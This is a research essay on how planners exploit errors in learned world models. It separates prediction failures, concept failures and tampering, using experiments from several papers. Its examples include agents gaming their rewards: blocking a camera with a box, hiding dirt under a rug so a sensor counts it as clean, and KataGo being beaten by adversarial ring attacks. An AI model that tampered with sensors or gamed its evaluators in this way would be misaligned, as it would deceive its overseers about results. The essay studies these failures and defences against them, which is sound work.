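You et al. trained world models similar in design to LeWorldModel on Push-T and on a task of moving between two rooms. For each task, they trained three models to predict one step ahead and three to predict several. They then planned with each model using a cross-entropy planner that drew 300 candidates per round.

The three single-step models for Push-T had nearly the same validation errors (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was 0.024. You and colleagues also measured how well each model's predictions matched the real outcomes of plans that the planner could reach, and this measure had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. Within one training run, the version with the lowest validation error succeeded 90% of the time, while a version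 saved one epoch earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

Some of this spread is probably luck. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, Pham and Bera report a standard error of 3.2 points on a success rate of 88% over 100 trials. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best of three identical models will look about 0.85 standard errors better than it is, and the worst about 0.85 worse. This would produce a spread of around 5 points by chance with 100 trials per model, and nearly 8 with 50. The observed spread of 14 points is larger, but You and colleagues say that one weak model accounts for part of the Push-T difference and that they need five models per condition. The 98% is also the best of several results from the same run, so it is probably too high.

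The correlations come from about a dozen runs, too few to rule out a moderate relationship between validation error and success. The models also had very similar validation errors, and a model with ten times the error might well plan much worse. The experiment supports the narrower claim that validation error is a poor way to choose between models that are already about equally accurate. The better-correlated measure didn't help with that choice either, since picking models by it worked no better than picking them by their success rate.

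On Push-T, models trained to predict several steps ahead succeeded 91.3% of the time on average, compared with 84.7% for single-step models. This fits the theory badly. You and colleagues argue that multi-step training should leave success unchanged, because it uses the same recordings and can't correct errors on states they don't cover. With three models of each kind, the difference could be chance, or errors on familiar states may matter more than the theory allows.

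### How much the bound says about a particular planner

To calculate *g*, You and colleagues also assume that the latent dynamics are linear apart from an error that grows in proportion to a state's distance from the training data, and they calculate how these errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. They then built artificial systems for which they could calculate both the bound and the planner's actual loss. In two systems where plans left the data and the dynamics were nonlinear, the planner lost 0.61 and 11.9, while the bound allowed losses of up to 20.5 and 564. When plans stayed close to the data, the planner lost nothing, although the bound allowed a loss of up to 7.2.

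A large bound is therefore poor evidence that a planner will fail, because it describes the worst case, in which the model underrates the best plan and overrates a terrible one by as much as possible. The actual errors may follow a quite different pattern. A small bound would be good evidence that the planner is safe, but calculating it requires knowing the largest error over every plan the search might consider. Executing a sample of plans, as Tian and colleagues did in a simulator, gives only a minimum for *g*, because the search may find a larger error than any in the sample.

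You and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the predicted cost that grows with a plan's distance from the training data. If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's underestimate of the cost, no plan can look better than it is. Like shrinkage, this makes unfamiliar plans less attractive, and too large a penalty will make the planner reject good new plans. The penalty also works only if the model represents unfamiliar plans differently from familiar ones. If it represents a warehouse of Liemonds in the same way as a warehouse of diamonds, both will get the same penalty, and the Liemonds will look as attractive as the diamonds.

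## Telling apart the three ways a plan can go wrong

If the robot's block ends up far from the spot, the world model may have predicted the push badly, the concept may respond to something other than the block, or the plan may have interfered with the camera. These faults need different repairs, and a bound on the planner's loss doesn't show which repair to make.

### Splitting the gap between score and outcome

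Let *P* be a plan's predicted score, *R* its realised score and *T* its true outcome on the same scale. Then

*P* − *T* = (*P* − *R*) + (*R* − *T*)

If *P* − *R* is large, the world model predicted a future that did not happen, which is a *prediction failure*. If *R* − *T* is large, the concept usually responds to what did happen even though its referent is absent, which is a *concept failure*.

A plan can also alter the sensors, memory or concept that will produce *R*. This is *tampering*. A robot that holds a photograph of the finished task in front of its camera gets a high realised score without moving the block, so the gap appears in *R* − *T*, just as it does in a concept failure. Separating the two takes one more measurement. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the score that the original concept gives when it reads sensors and records that the plan left alone, such as a second camera. Then

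*P* − *T* = (*P* − *R*) + (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) + (*R*<sub>0</sub> − *T*)

and *R* − *R*<sub>0</sub> measures the tampering. Here are three invented plans for the robot, all of which leave the block well away from the spot:

| Plan | *P* | *R* | *R*<sub>0</sub> | *T* | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jab the block quickly | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Prediction |
| Park the block where its shadow covers the spot | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Concept |
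| Hold a photograph in front of the camera | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Tampering |

With the shadow plan, every score the system can compute agrees, and only the person with the ruler finds anything wrong.

The terms can cancel. If the world model's error lowers a plan's score by 0.4 and the concept's error raises it by 0.4, the predicted score matches the true outcome and hides both errors. A large term also doesn't prove that the error changed the planner's choice, because all the plans may share it. Finding out why the planner chose a bad plan requires comparing that plan with a better one.

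Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, split the loss from a choice in this way. They took 128 candidates from the planner's last round and ran each in a simulator. Let *j* be the plan the model picks, *k* the plan with the best realised score and *m* the plan with the best true outcome. If *q* is a plan's physical error, such as the block's distance from its goal, then

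*q*<sub>j</sub> − *q*<sub>m</sub> = (*q*<sub>j</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>) + (*q*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>m</sub>)

Perfect predictions would remove *q*<sub>j</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>, but the loss *q*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>m</sub> would remain because the concept itself ranks *k* above *m*. The first difference can be negative when a wrong prediction happens to lead to a better plan.

### Three failed attempts to move a cube

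Zeng and colleagues examined three failures of LeWorldModel on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube to match a goal picture. An attempt succeeds if the cube comes within 4 cm of its goal. The planner scores each plan by the squared latent distance between the predicted outcome and the goal picture, so lower is better. The realised score is the same distance, but measured by encoding the image the simulator produces after running the plan.

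In two of the cases, Zeng and colleagues restored the simulator to the moment of decision and ran another candidate that the planner had already scored during its search. One of these cases is a prediction failure. The predicted cost was 2.87 for the planner's own plan and 55.00 for the alternative, but the realised costs were 227.16 and 81.32. The alternative succeeded after 22 steps, while the original attempt did not succeed in its 50. The model underestimated the cost of both plans, by about 224 for the planner's own plan and 26 for the alternative, and this difference was large enough to reverse their ranking. The encoder ranked the two outcomes correctly when it received the actual images.

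The other replay shows a concept failure. The planner's plan left the cube 10.00 cm from the goal, and the alternative left it 1.49 cm away. Even with perfect predictions, a planner choosing between the two would have picked the plan that failed, because its realised cost was 207.37 and the alternative's was 345.24. The goal is a picture of the whole scene, so the arm's position could also affect the cost, but the alternative was closer to the goal over the complete physical state too, at a distance of 0.473 against 2.026. Centimetres and costs have different units, so *R* − *T* has no numerical value here. The evidence for a concept failure is that the realised cost and the physical distance rank the two plans in opposite orders.

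The remaining case is harder to classify. Zeng and colleagues changed only the look of the images that the planner received, leaving the arm, the cube and the goal where they were, and the attempt failed. When they restored the original look for the first planning call alone, the attempt succeeded after 21 steps. The encoder had represented the same scene differently because it looked different, which is the kind of error that causes concept failures. But the predictor starts from that altered latent state, so its predictions may also have become worse. The case is not tampering, because the researchers, not a plan, changed the images.

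These are selected cases from failed attempts, and Zeng and colleagues claim only to have found where the ranking went wrong, not what in the network caused the error. The planner also executes the average of its best candidates rather than any single one, so the replays don't show exactly what it would have done with a correct ranking.

### How often the errors occur

Zeng and colleagues also measured three error rates on larger samples:

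- *Appearance.* They took an image, a second image of a physically similar state and a third of a less similar one, and kept the cases where the encoder placed the similar pair closer together. The rate is the share of these in which the order no longer held after a change of brightness, tint or pattern in all three images.
- *State.* They compared an image with others from the most similar and least similar quarters of a reference set. The rate is the share of comparisons in which the encoder placed the dissimilar state at least as close as the similar one.
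- *Prediction.* They ran seven fixed actions from the same state for 25 steps each. Some pairs of results differed a lot physically and others only a little. The rate is the share of comparisons in which the encoded results showed this correctly but the predicted results did not.

They then trained new models with PhyLatent, which adds five terms to LeWorldModel's training objective. These terms penalise changes in the latent state when only the scene's appearance changes, train the latent state so that physical quantities such as the cube's position can be recovered from it, and improve how the model represents the futures that different actions lead to. The table gives percentages for LeWorldModel first, then PhyLatent. In Reacher, the planner moves a jointed arm into a target posture.

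| Task | Appearance | State | Prediction | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 19.6 → 11.0 | 45.5 → 32.8 | 14.5 → 7.7 | 69.7 → 81.7 |
| Two rooms | 17.2 → 4.7 | 47.7 → 26.7 | 14.1 → 9.2 | 83.2 → 96.8 |
| Reacher | 18.6 → 7.7 | 47.6 → 33.5 | 15.5 → 15.1 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Push-T | 9.9 → 3.4 | 38.4 → 30.7 | 6.6 → 2.1 | 84.5 → 85.5 |

An encoder that placed images at random would have a state rate of about 50%, so LeWorldModel's 45.5% on Cube is close to chance. The model can still solve most Cube problems, perhaps because the planner mainly compares scenes near the goal, while this test draws on the whole data set.

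None of these rates is a share of failed plans, and each comes from a different selection of cases, so they don't show that concept failures are three times as common as prediction failures. Lu and colleagues, who used the planner's own candidates, found that prediction failures were more common. Depending on the model and task, better predictions would have turned a bad choice into a nearly optimal one in 28–94% of starting states. In 0–20%, the choice would have stayed bad even with perfect predictions. The result for Cube is disputed, since Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found that even the realised cost there is almost unrelated to the block's distance from its goal. Part of the difference may be because Lu and colleagues tested only the top choice, while Min and colleagues tested the ranking of 300 candidates.

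Retraining lowered every rate except Reacher's prediction rate, where the small change could be chance. Planning improved by 12 points on Cube and almost 14 in the two rooms, but hardly at all on the other two tasks. On Reacher, the appearance rate fell by more than half while success stayed the same.

The lower rates may not have caused the better planning. When Zeng and colleagues removed the term that aligns predicted with observed futures, the state rate on Cube fell further, to 28.9%, but success also fell, from 81.7% to 79.3%. Sub-JEPA, a rival method that changes only how the latent states spread out, averaged 86.3% success over the four tasks, compared with 86.5% for PhyLatent. Most comparisons also use a single trained model per method and task, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

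Retraining greatly improved the model's representation of its own arm but hardly improved its representation of the cube it was supposed to move. A probe of the latent state could recover 65% of the variation in the gripper's position and angle before retraining and 98% after. For the cube, the share rose only from 78% to 79%.

### Repairing predictions

The obvious way to fix a prediction failure is to train the model more. Lu and colleagues continued training six released models, using three variants of the procedure for each. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the effect on the choice of plans was uneven. For DINO-WM on Push-T, one variant closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and the choices it would have made using realised costs. On Cube, another variant cut LeWorldModel's prediction error by 23% without detectably improving its choices, because much of the error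 it removed was shared by all the candidate plans or was too small to change which one looked best.

If unfamiliar plans cause most prediction failures, training on the planner's own candidate plans and their real results should help. Lu and colleagues compared training with and without such plans and found no detectable difference, though the training runs were short.

Combining models worked better. Three models score every candidate, and the planner puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and penalizes candidates on which the models disagree. A plan that looks good only because of one model's mistake then loses much of its advantage. On Push-T, success rose to 92.0%, from 89.6% with a single model. Giving a single model three times as many candidates left it at 89.3%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. But over nine comparisons planned in advance, the average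 gain was only half a percentage point. Models trained on the same data share most of their errors, and averaging can't remove an error that all of them make. It also can't fix a wrong goal. If all three models represent Liemonds as diamonds, a plan that produces a warehouse of Liemonds will still score well.

### Repairing the concept

Sometimes the latent state contains the right information, but the score computed from it is a poor guide to the goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reports a clear case in a task where an agent moves between two rooms. The latent distance that the planner minimises stops rising once the agent is about 80 units from its goal, and beyond about 120 it falls slightly. An agent far from its goal can therefore improve its score by moving further away. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended further from the goal than they began. Yet a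 linear probe could read the agent's position from the same latent state almost perfectly.

Singh left the world model unchanged and replaced only the cost function. Using the distance between decoded positions as the cost raised success on goals 100 steps away from 26% to 88%. A cost trained to estimate the number of steps between two images raised it to 98%. The learned cost tracked distance in space less accurately, but it was 24% higher for pairs of places on opposite sides of the wall, which an agent can travel between only through the door.

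The learned cost did much less well on LeWorldModel's original weights. It reached 34%, compared with 70% for decoded position and 14% before the repair. Singh had first trained it only on encodings of real images, but a planner applies it to predicted latent states, and that model's predictions were less accurate. Training it on predicted states as well helped but did not close the gap. A repair to the concept can therefore introduce errors that appear only during planning. The study covers one environment, with 50 attempts per condition and one training run per model.

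For a retargeted planner, Singh's repair would mean choosing a better concept from the same latent state. That can work only if the latent state differs between the plans that the old concept failed to separate. Otherwise, the model itself needs training on cases where the difference matters. Zeng and colleagues could use the cube's true position for such training because the simulator supplied it, but nobody has an equally reliable label for "what the user intends".

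### Tampering in a small grid-world

None of these block-moving experiments tests tampering. The encoder's weights stay fixed while the system plans, the arm can't edit the goal picture, and the researchers did not look for plans that interfere with the camera.

*MONA* (2025), which is about preventing agents from learning multi-step tricks, includes a grid-world where an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box, pushes the other into the hole, and then pushes in the first. It earns 2 points before deductions, compared with 1 for the intended plan. The agent predicts all this correctly, so *P* − *R* is zero. With an unobstructed camera, the episode would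 have ended after one box, so *R* − *R*<sub>0</sub> is about 1 point.

A cleaning robot shows the difference between tampering and a concept failure. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), the robot can carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it, and a sensor counts covered squares as clean. An agent trained on the sensor's count covered dirt twice and took none to the bin. This is a concept failure because the sensor still works normally and a second sensor of the same kind would give the same count. The robot would be tampering if it put the rug over the sensor instead.

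Osei also proves that the dirt the sensor counts as removed always equals the total of the dirt in the bin, the dirt under rugs, and any dirt the robot is still carrying at the end. A penalty on the last two therefore targets exactly the gap between the sensor's count and the dirt in the bin. With this penalty and some demonstrations of honest cleaning, the agent delivered two of the four pieces of dirt and covered none. The proof works because Osei built a world with only two ways to cheat, whereas an engineer who retargets a planner has no complete list of the ways it could cheat.

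### Detecting and preventing tampering

To detect tampering, a tester has to watch the parts that produce the score as well as the score itself. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. A saved copy of the concept will expose a plan that rewrote the concept. But if the plan put a photograph in front of the camera, the saved copy would score it as highly as the working version does, so the tester needs a second sensor.

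A change to a sensor or memory doesn't by itself show that the goal gave the planner a reason to make it. *REALab* (2020), a platform for studying tampering, separately measures how well an agent does its real task and how much it has corrupted its feedback. Random exploration can also corrupt feedback, and an agent can corrupt some of it while still doing its task well, so *REALab* recommends comparing both measurements with those of a baseline agent. For a retargeted planner, the baseline could be the same planner with a different goal. If both planners block the camera equally often, the new goal is probably not the cause.

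The agent may not be able to recognise tampering. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a robot that should water tomatoes can stand on a square that alters its observations so that every tomato looks watered. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the square changes what it sees or actually waters the tomatoes, as a sprinkler switch would.

Scoring the predicted world with the present concept removes one incentive to tamper, as the money example showed. *MONA* removes another by shortening the agent's planning. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the step, based on whether the step seems good in advance. In the box world, an agent trained this way doesn't block the camera. In another task, where a language model decided on loan applications, approval came from simulating the rest of the episode and scoring its outcome, and the model again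 learned to cheat. With short planning, the agent can't follow a long plan whose value the overseer fails to see, and finding such plans is a large part of what a powerful search is for. The method also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step.

### Other ways to divide the failures

Turner and Baker's examples of how a search could defeat a diamond evaluator mostly fit this division. The search may favour plans whose outcomes the model of the future gets badly wrong, which is a prediction failure. It may also find objects that activate the diamond concept more strongly than diamonds do, which is a concept failure. Another of their plans impairs the people evaluating it while they read it. That is tampering, but it happens before anyone carries out the plan. If unimpaired people later scored the result, the gap would appear in *P* − *R* and look like a bad prediction.

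The formula doesn't cover one of the examples, in which the engineer chooses the wrong goal. If an evaluator counts the diamonds that exist in a hundred years, a plan might produce a great many for that day only. The predictions could be accurate, the concept correct and the sensors intact, so all three terms would be zero.

Min and colleagues recommend testing representation, prediction and planning separately. If realised costs rank the candidates poorly by physical distance, the representation or the goal measure is at fault, which corresponds to a concept failure. If realised costs rank them well but predicted costs do not, the predictions are at fault, which corresponds to a prediction failure. The planning stage concerns whether the search turns good scores into good choices, and the formula has no term for it. If a search stops at a mediocre plan with an accurate score of 0.4, then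 *P* = *R* = *T*, and the tester can detect the problem only by comparing that plan with a better one.

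## Checking whether prediction errors correct the concept

A system that carries out a bad plan observes the result and can learn from it. If it learns enough, exploitation might correct itself, because each bad plan would provide evidence against similar plans.

Suppose the robot's world model wrongly predicts that a fast jab will leave the block on the target spot. The planner chooses the jab, and the next camera image shows the block nine centimetres away. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between prediction and image, and the jab scores lower in the next search. Since the planner favours plans that the model overrates, it collects data where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

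The argument also applies to concepts, because a system keeps the concepts that help it predict. If the robot's block concept also responded to shadows, the model would predict that the arm could push shadows around the table, and it would be wrong every time. These errors would keep the concept limited to blocks without anyone having to label examples.

### Learning from the planner's own data

Ross and Bagnell proved a version of this for predictions in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). They compared two ways of learning a world model and then planning with it.

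The simpler way is to collect data once, fit a model and plan. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and *c* is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often the data do. Apart from any shortfall in the planning itself, the planner's policy costs more than a rival policy by at most

½ (*c*<sub>planner</sub> + *c*<sub>rival</sub>) · *H* · *ε*

Here *ε* is the model's average prediction error on the training data, and *H* is a constant that grows with the range of possible costs and with how far ahead they count. Suppose the rival visits no situation more than 4 times as often as it occurs in the data, while the planner's policy jabs the block 500 times as often as happens in the data. The multiplier in front of *H* is then 252. Ross and Bagnell expect bad cases like this to be common, because a model can badly underestimate costs where data are scarce,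 and the planner favors places with low predicted costs.

The other way is to keep collecting. In each round, half of the new data come from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations, and half from running the planner's current policy in the real system. The engineer refits the model on everything so far, plans again and repeats. The bound becomes

*c*<sub>rival</sub> · *H* · (*ε*<sub>best</sub> + *ε*<sub>regret</sub>)

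where *ε*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type achieves on all the data, and *ε*<sub>regret</sub> shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. In the example, the multiplier falls from 252 to 4. The planner's own ratio has disappeared, because the planner's habits now shape the data. The guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, or a random mixture of them, though not necessarily the last one.

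Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly in a circle with its nose pointing inwards. Learning from the helicopter's own flights worked with all three sources of exploration data they tried, whereas collecting data once produced good hovering with only one. They also tried an older method that used the expert's flights in the first round and only the helicopter's own flights afterwards. It improved for a while and then stalled, and they attribute the stall to a lack of exploration.

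The theorem has two conditions that matter for retargeting. At least one model of the chosen type must fit all the data well, or the result may still be poor. Ross and Bagnell also assume that the cost function is known, so their guarantee covers how well the system predicts what a plan will do, but not whether it scores the result correctly.

### What a competent agent must know

A second argument comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

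They consider an agent that achieves every goal in a large class at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, anyone can compute an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

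√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. For example, the robot's goal might be to either move left first and have the block slip on at most *k* of the next 100 pushes, or move right first and have it slip on more than *k*. The first move shows which alternative the robot treats as more likely. If it moves right for every *k* below 30 and left for every *k* of 30 or more, the block slips on about 30% of pushes. An agent that could not tell how often the block slips would often pick the less likely alternative, and would fail too often to count as competent.

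With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07 when *P* is 0.3. When *P* is 0.001, the bound is almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. A competent agent may therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters here because a hard search may depend on such an event.

The experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every trained agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The paper also proves that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model.

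The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half.

These results support the claim that a capable planner has good predictions to work with, but they give less support to the claim that its concepts pick out the right things. In the theorem, the agent receives its goals from outside, in a formal language that names states directly. An agent that can make either diamonds or Liemonds alone on request must know which process yields which. But an engineer who retargets a planner has to find a concept inside the system, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that concept covers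 diamonds, Liemonds or both. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Whether looking for diamonds sharpens the concept

The optimist in the discussion of Liemonds argued that ordinary ways of looking for diamonds mostly turn up diamonds, and that these examples make the agent's concept more accurate. The better concept improves the agent's search, which further raises the share of real diamonds among its finds, in what the optimist called a virtuous cycle. The pessimist had compared finding a Liemond to finding a needle in a haystack, and the optimist replied that the haystack changes depending on where the agent looks.

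This is plausible for an agent that begins with ordinary ways of getting diamonds. But if the agent searches hard and first finds an easy way to make Liemonds, it will soon have many of them, and further learning from its own experience will fit the concept to Liemonds instead of diamonds. The pessimist made the related point that an agent that repeats what worked well needs a reliable way to judge afterwards what worked, or it may start counting its failures as successes.

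### What feedback does not reach

Feedback arrives only after the model has acted. That delay is harmless if a robot has jabbed a block, but serious if a company has spent forged notes. In the pessimist's rough sketch, a search finds a new flaw to exploit about every 100 training steps, and human labels take about 50 steps to correct it. The system would then be exploiting some flaw about half the time, even with people marking the bad outcomes.

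Feedback also covers only the plan that the system carries out, not the thousands it may have scored. If the model overrates a plan, the planner is likely to try it and expose the mistake. If the model underrates a plan, the planner never tries it and the mistake remains, which may partly explain why the helicopter stalled without fresh demonstrations. This imbalance is fairly convenient for safety, because overrated plans are the ones planners exploit. But correcting one overrated plan moves the next most overrated plan to the top. If a model overrates 200 plans and each failure corrects only one, the system must fail 200 times to correct them all. Feedback works much faster if one failure teaches the model about a whole family of similar plans, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

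Learning a new distinction raises a different problem, because it may leave unclear what the goal refers to. Suppose the system has treated diamonds and Liemonds as the same thing, and then learns to tell them apart by how they break. It now predicts both better, but that doesn't determine whether its goal, which used to cover both, should now cover diamonds, Liemonds or both. People have settled such cases in different ways. When chemists found that the stones sold as jade were two different minerals, both kept the name, but people don't call pyrite gold even though it looks like gold.

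A little algebra makes the point clearer. Say the concept's score for a latent state *z* is the product *w*·*z*, where *w* is a fixed list of weights of the kind that a linear probe supplies. At first, diamonds and Liemonds share the latent state *z*<sub>0</sub>. Further training separates them, so that diamonds move to *z*<sub>0</sub> + *u* and Liemonds to *z*<sub>0</sub> − *u*. Their scores become

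*w*·*z*<sub>0</sub> + *w*·*u* for diamonds, and *w*·*z*<sub>0</sub> − *w*·*u* for Liemonds.

If *w*·*u* is zero, the scores are still equal, and the planner keeps making whichever is easier to make. If *w*·*u* is positive, diamonds score higher, and if it is negative, Liemonds do. Training reduces a prediction error that does not contain *w*, so it does not push *w*·*u* towards a positive value. An engineer could fit new weights, but that requires labelled examples of both diamonds and Liemonds, and then the labels, rather than the prediction errors, would correct the concept.

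Prediction errors also can't correct a deception that the model can predict. If a robot holds a photograph of the finished task in front of its camera, the camera image is very easy to predict, probably easier than an image of a moving block. Once the model has learned what the camera will show, it has no error left to learn from. A defender of the grounding argument could reasonably reply that the robot will put the photograph down at some point, and that its model can predict the next image only if it has kept track of the real block. That helps only if the training data include such moments and the goal is computed from the part of the model that tracks the block.

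### What training keeps and discards

A network keeps only the details that reduce its training error, and a different training signal can preserve different ones. This undermines another assumption of the grounding argument, that prediction requires a detailed picture of the world.

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* shows this with a simulated aircraft engine whose true condition the experimenters know. The engine wears out slowly, but dust and other deposits, called fouling, hide the wear from the sensors until maintenance removes the deposits. An encoder trained for reward tracked the fouling, because the agent had to react to it, and discarded information about the wear. An encoder trained for prediction recovered the wear better but barely tracked the fouling.

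The result for reward does not conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because this agent had one task and the theorem concerns agents with many tasks. The result for prediction is a bigger problem for the grounding argument, because the encoder trained for prediction left out fouling, even though fouling was real, affected the sensors, and changed with the agent's own actions. If an engineer had wanted a planner to keep the engine clean, that encoder would have given it a poor concept to work with.

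The best method was to train the encoder for prediction first, freeze it, and then train the agent for reward on top of it. This matched the reward of an agent trained in one go and recovered the wear better. But freezing the encoder is a problem for the argument from feedback, because a frozen encoder cannot learn any distinction that later experience reveals.

### When the goal trains the world model

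So far, prediction error has been the world model's only training signal. Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that it should remain the only one, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, is for making decisions, and the world model should not make any.

If a high predicted score also counts in the world model's training, the model can improve its training result by predicting happier futures. This is a form of wishful thinking, and its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the model has seen the result of some plan *n* times, with an average of *y*, and must choose a prediction *ŷ*. Training minimises the squared errors minus a bonus of *λ* for each point of predicted score:

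*n*(*ŷ* − *y*)² − *λŷ*

The minimum is at *ŷ* = *y* + *λ*/(2*n*). With *λ* = 1, the model overrates a plan it has seen 100 times by 0.005 and a plan it has seen once by 0.5. For a plan it has never seen, nothing in the formula limits the optimism at all. The overrating is therefore greatest for unfamiliar plans, where a hard search would look for it anyway. (Training a model to predict scores *accurately* does not have this effect, because a prediction that is too high then counts as an error.)

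An engineer could cause this by accident. After retargeting, the engineer might naturally train the planner and the world model together for high scores on the new goal. Unless the engineer stops that training signal from changing the world model, part of the apparent progress will come from the world model's overly optimistic predictions.

Byrnes describes a subtler route to bad predictions, in which people act on a model's forecasts but the model has no information about their actions. For example, a model might forecast share prices. When it forecasts a rise, people buy, which pushes the price up, but when it forecasts a fall, they do nothing. Its forecasts of rises therefore tend to come true, while its forecasts of falls are often wrong, so it gradually stops forecasting falls. The model ends up with a distorted picture of share prices even though every correction came from real prediction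 errors.

Byrnes proposes giving the model the missing information, so that it can learn that prices rose because people bought. A planner normally supplies this information already, because its world model receives the plan as an input, as LeWorldModel's predictor does. Byrnes also recommends training the model to predict existing data, such as the hidden next word of an old text, because a system can't make those predictions come true by interfering with the world. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a safe world model this way, but he considers that a very small step towards a safe system, because the part that assigns value to outcomes remains dangerous.

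### Retraining on the planner's own plans

The best-known early case of a planner exploiting a learned model involved no feedback. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulator of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but this did not work in the real game. *RENEW* (2026) cites their work among its sources on such exploitation.

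The natural remedy is the one Ross and Bagnell analysed. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried it on DINO-WM, the world model from the wall task. Their planner uses gradient descent. It calculates how changing each number in the plan would affect the predicted cost, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower it. On a maze task, the predicted cost fell steadily while the actual cost hardly improved.

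To correct this, they repeatedly ran the planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the recorded outcomes. They also tested *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it nudges the latent state and the action in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from these altered inputs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column shows results for the cross-entropy planner with the original model.

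| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Training on the planner's own plans helped only in the maze, and even there it did not reduce the gap between predicted and realised cost. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a lack of data on the visited states is not necessarily the cause.

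Adversarial training did better, although it added no new observations. It trains the model to change its predictions little when its input changes slightly, which removes many of the small irregularities that gradient descent follows. The planner seems to have exploited these irregularities more than gaps in the model's training data. New data correct the model at the points the planner has visited, but may leave it just as irregular between them.

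This is evidence against the hope that a planner's mistakes will quickly correct themselves, and it agrees with Lu and colleagues, who found no detectable benefit from training on the planner's candidates. It does not refute Ross and Bagnell, whose guarantee requires data from exploration as well as from the planner, and enough rounds for the regret to become small. Their helicopter experiments also used far simpler models, which are easier to correct everywhere at once.

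Other recent work is divided, partly because much of it hasn't tested the question. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) states that training on real attempts, including failures, can fix much of the error in a model's predictions, but its own experiments keep the world models frozen. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright. It attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. Replanning also uses feedback, but each new observation corrects the starting point of the next plan without changing the model.

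Exploitation also depends on the type of planner. In the maze, the cross-entropy planner showed almost no gap between predicted and realised cost. But Tian and colleagues found that it exploited the model on the wall task, and *CriticJEPA* (2026) mentions that it also exploited the upper level of a two-level version of LeWorldModel.

### Go programs that had played millions of games

Feedback is more likely to correct a model's concepts in Go than in almost any other setting. The rules are exact, every game ends with a known result, and a program can play as many games against itself as its developers have the computing power to run. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses its moves by combining a search with a neural network that evaluates positions. Its training corrects those evaluations using the true outcome of each game, which is more than prediction-error feedback provides.

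*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) nevertheless found a major weakness in KataGo by training an attacking program against a fixed copy of it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo fails to detect the danger. It can win even when KataGo's search makes ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

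KataGo had not met this problem in self-play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never punishes it. They tested three defences:

- *Known positions.* KataGo's developer began some training games from positions with such rings. These games made up 0.08% of self-play at first and a few tenths of a percent later.
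- *Repeated attack and defence.* Over nine rounds, the researchers trained the program against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved program.
- *A different network.* They built a strong Go program with another type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type was at fault. Ring attacks beat it too.

Training on known positions worked against the original attacker, which never beat the defended program. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers most of the time. New attackers still found ways through:

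| Program | Search visits per move | Wins for an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, without defences | 4,096 | 97% |
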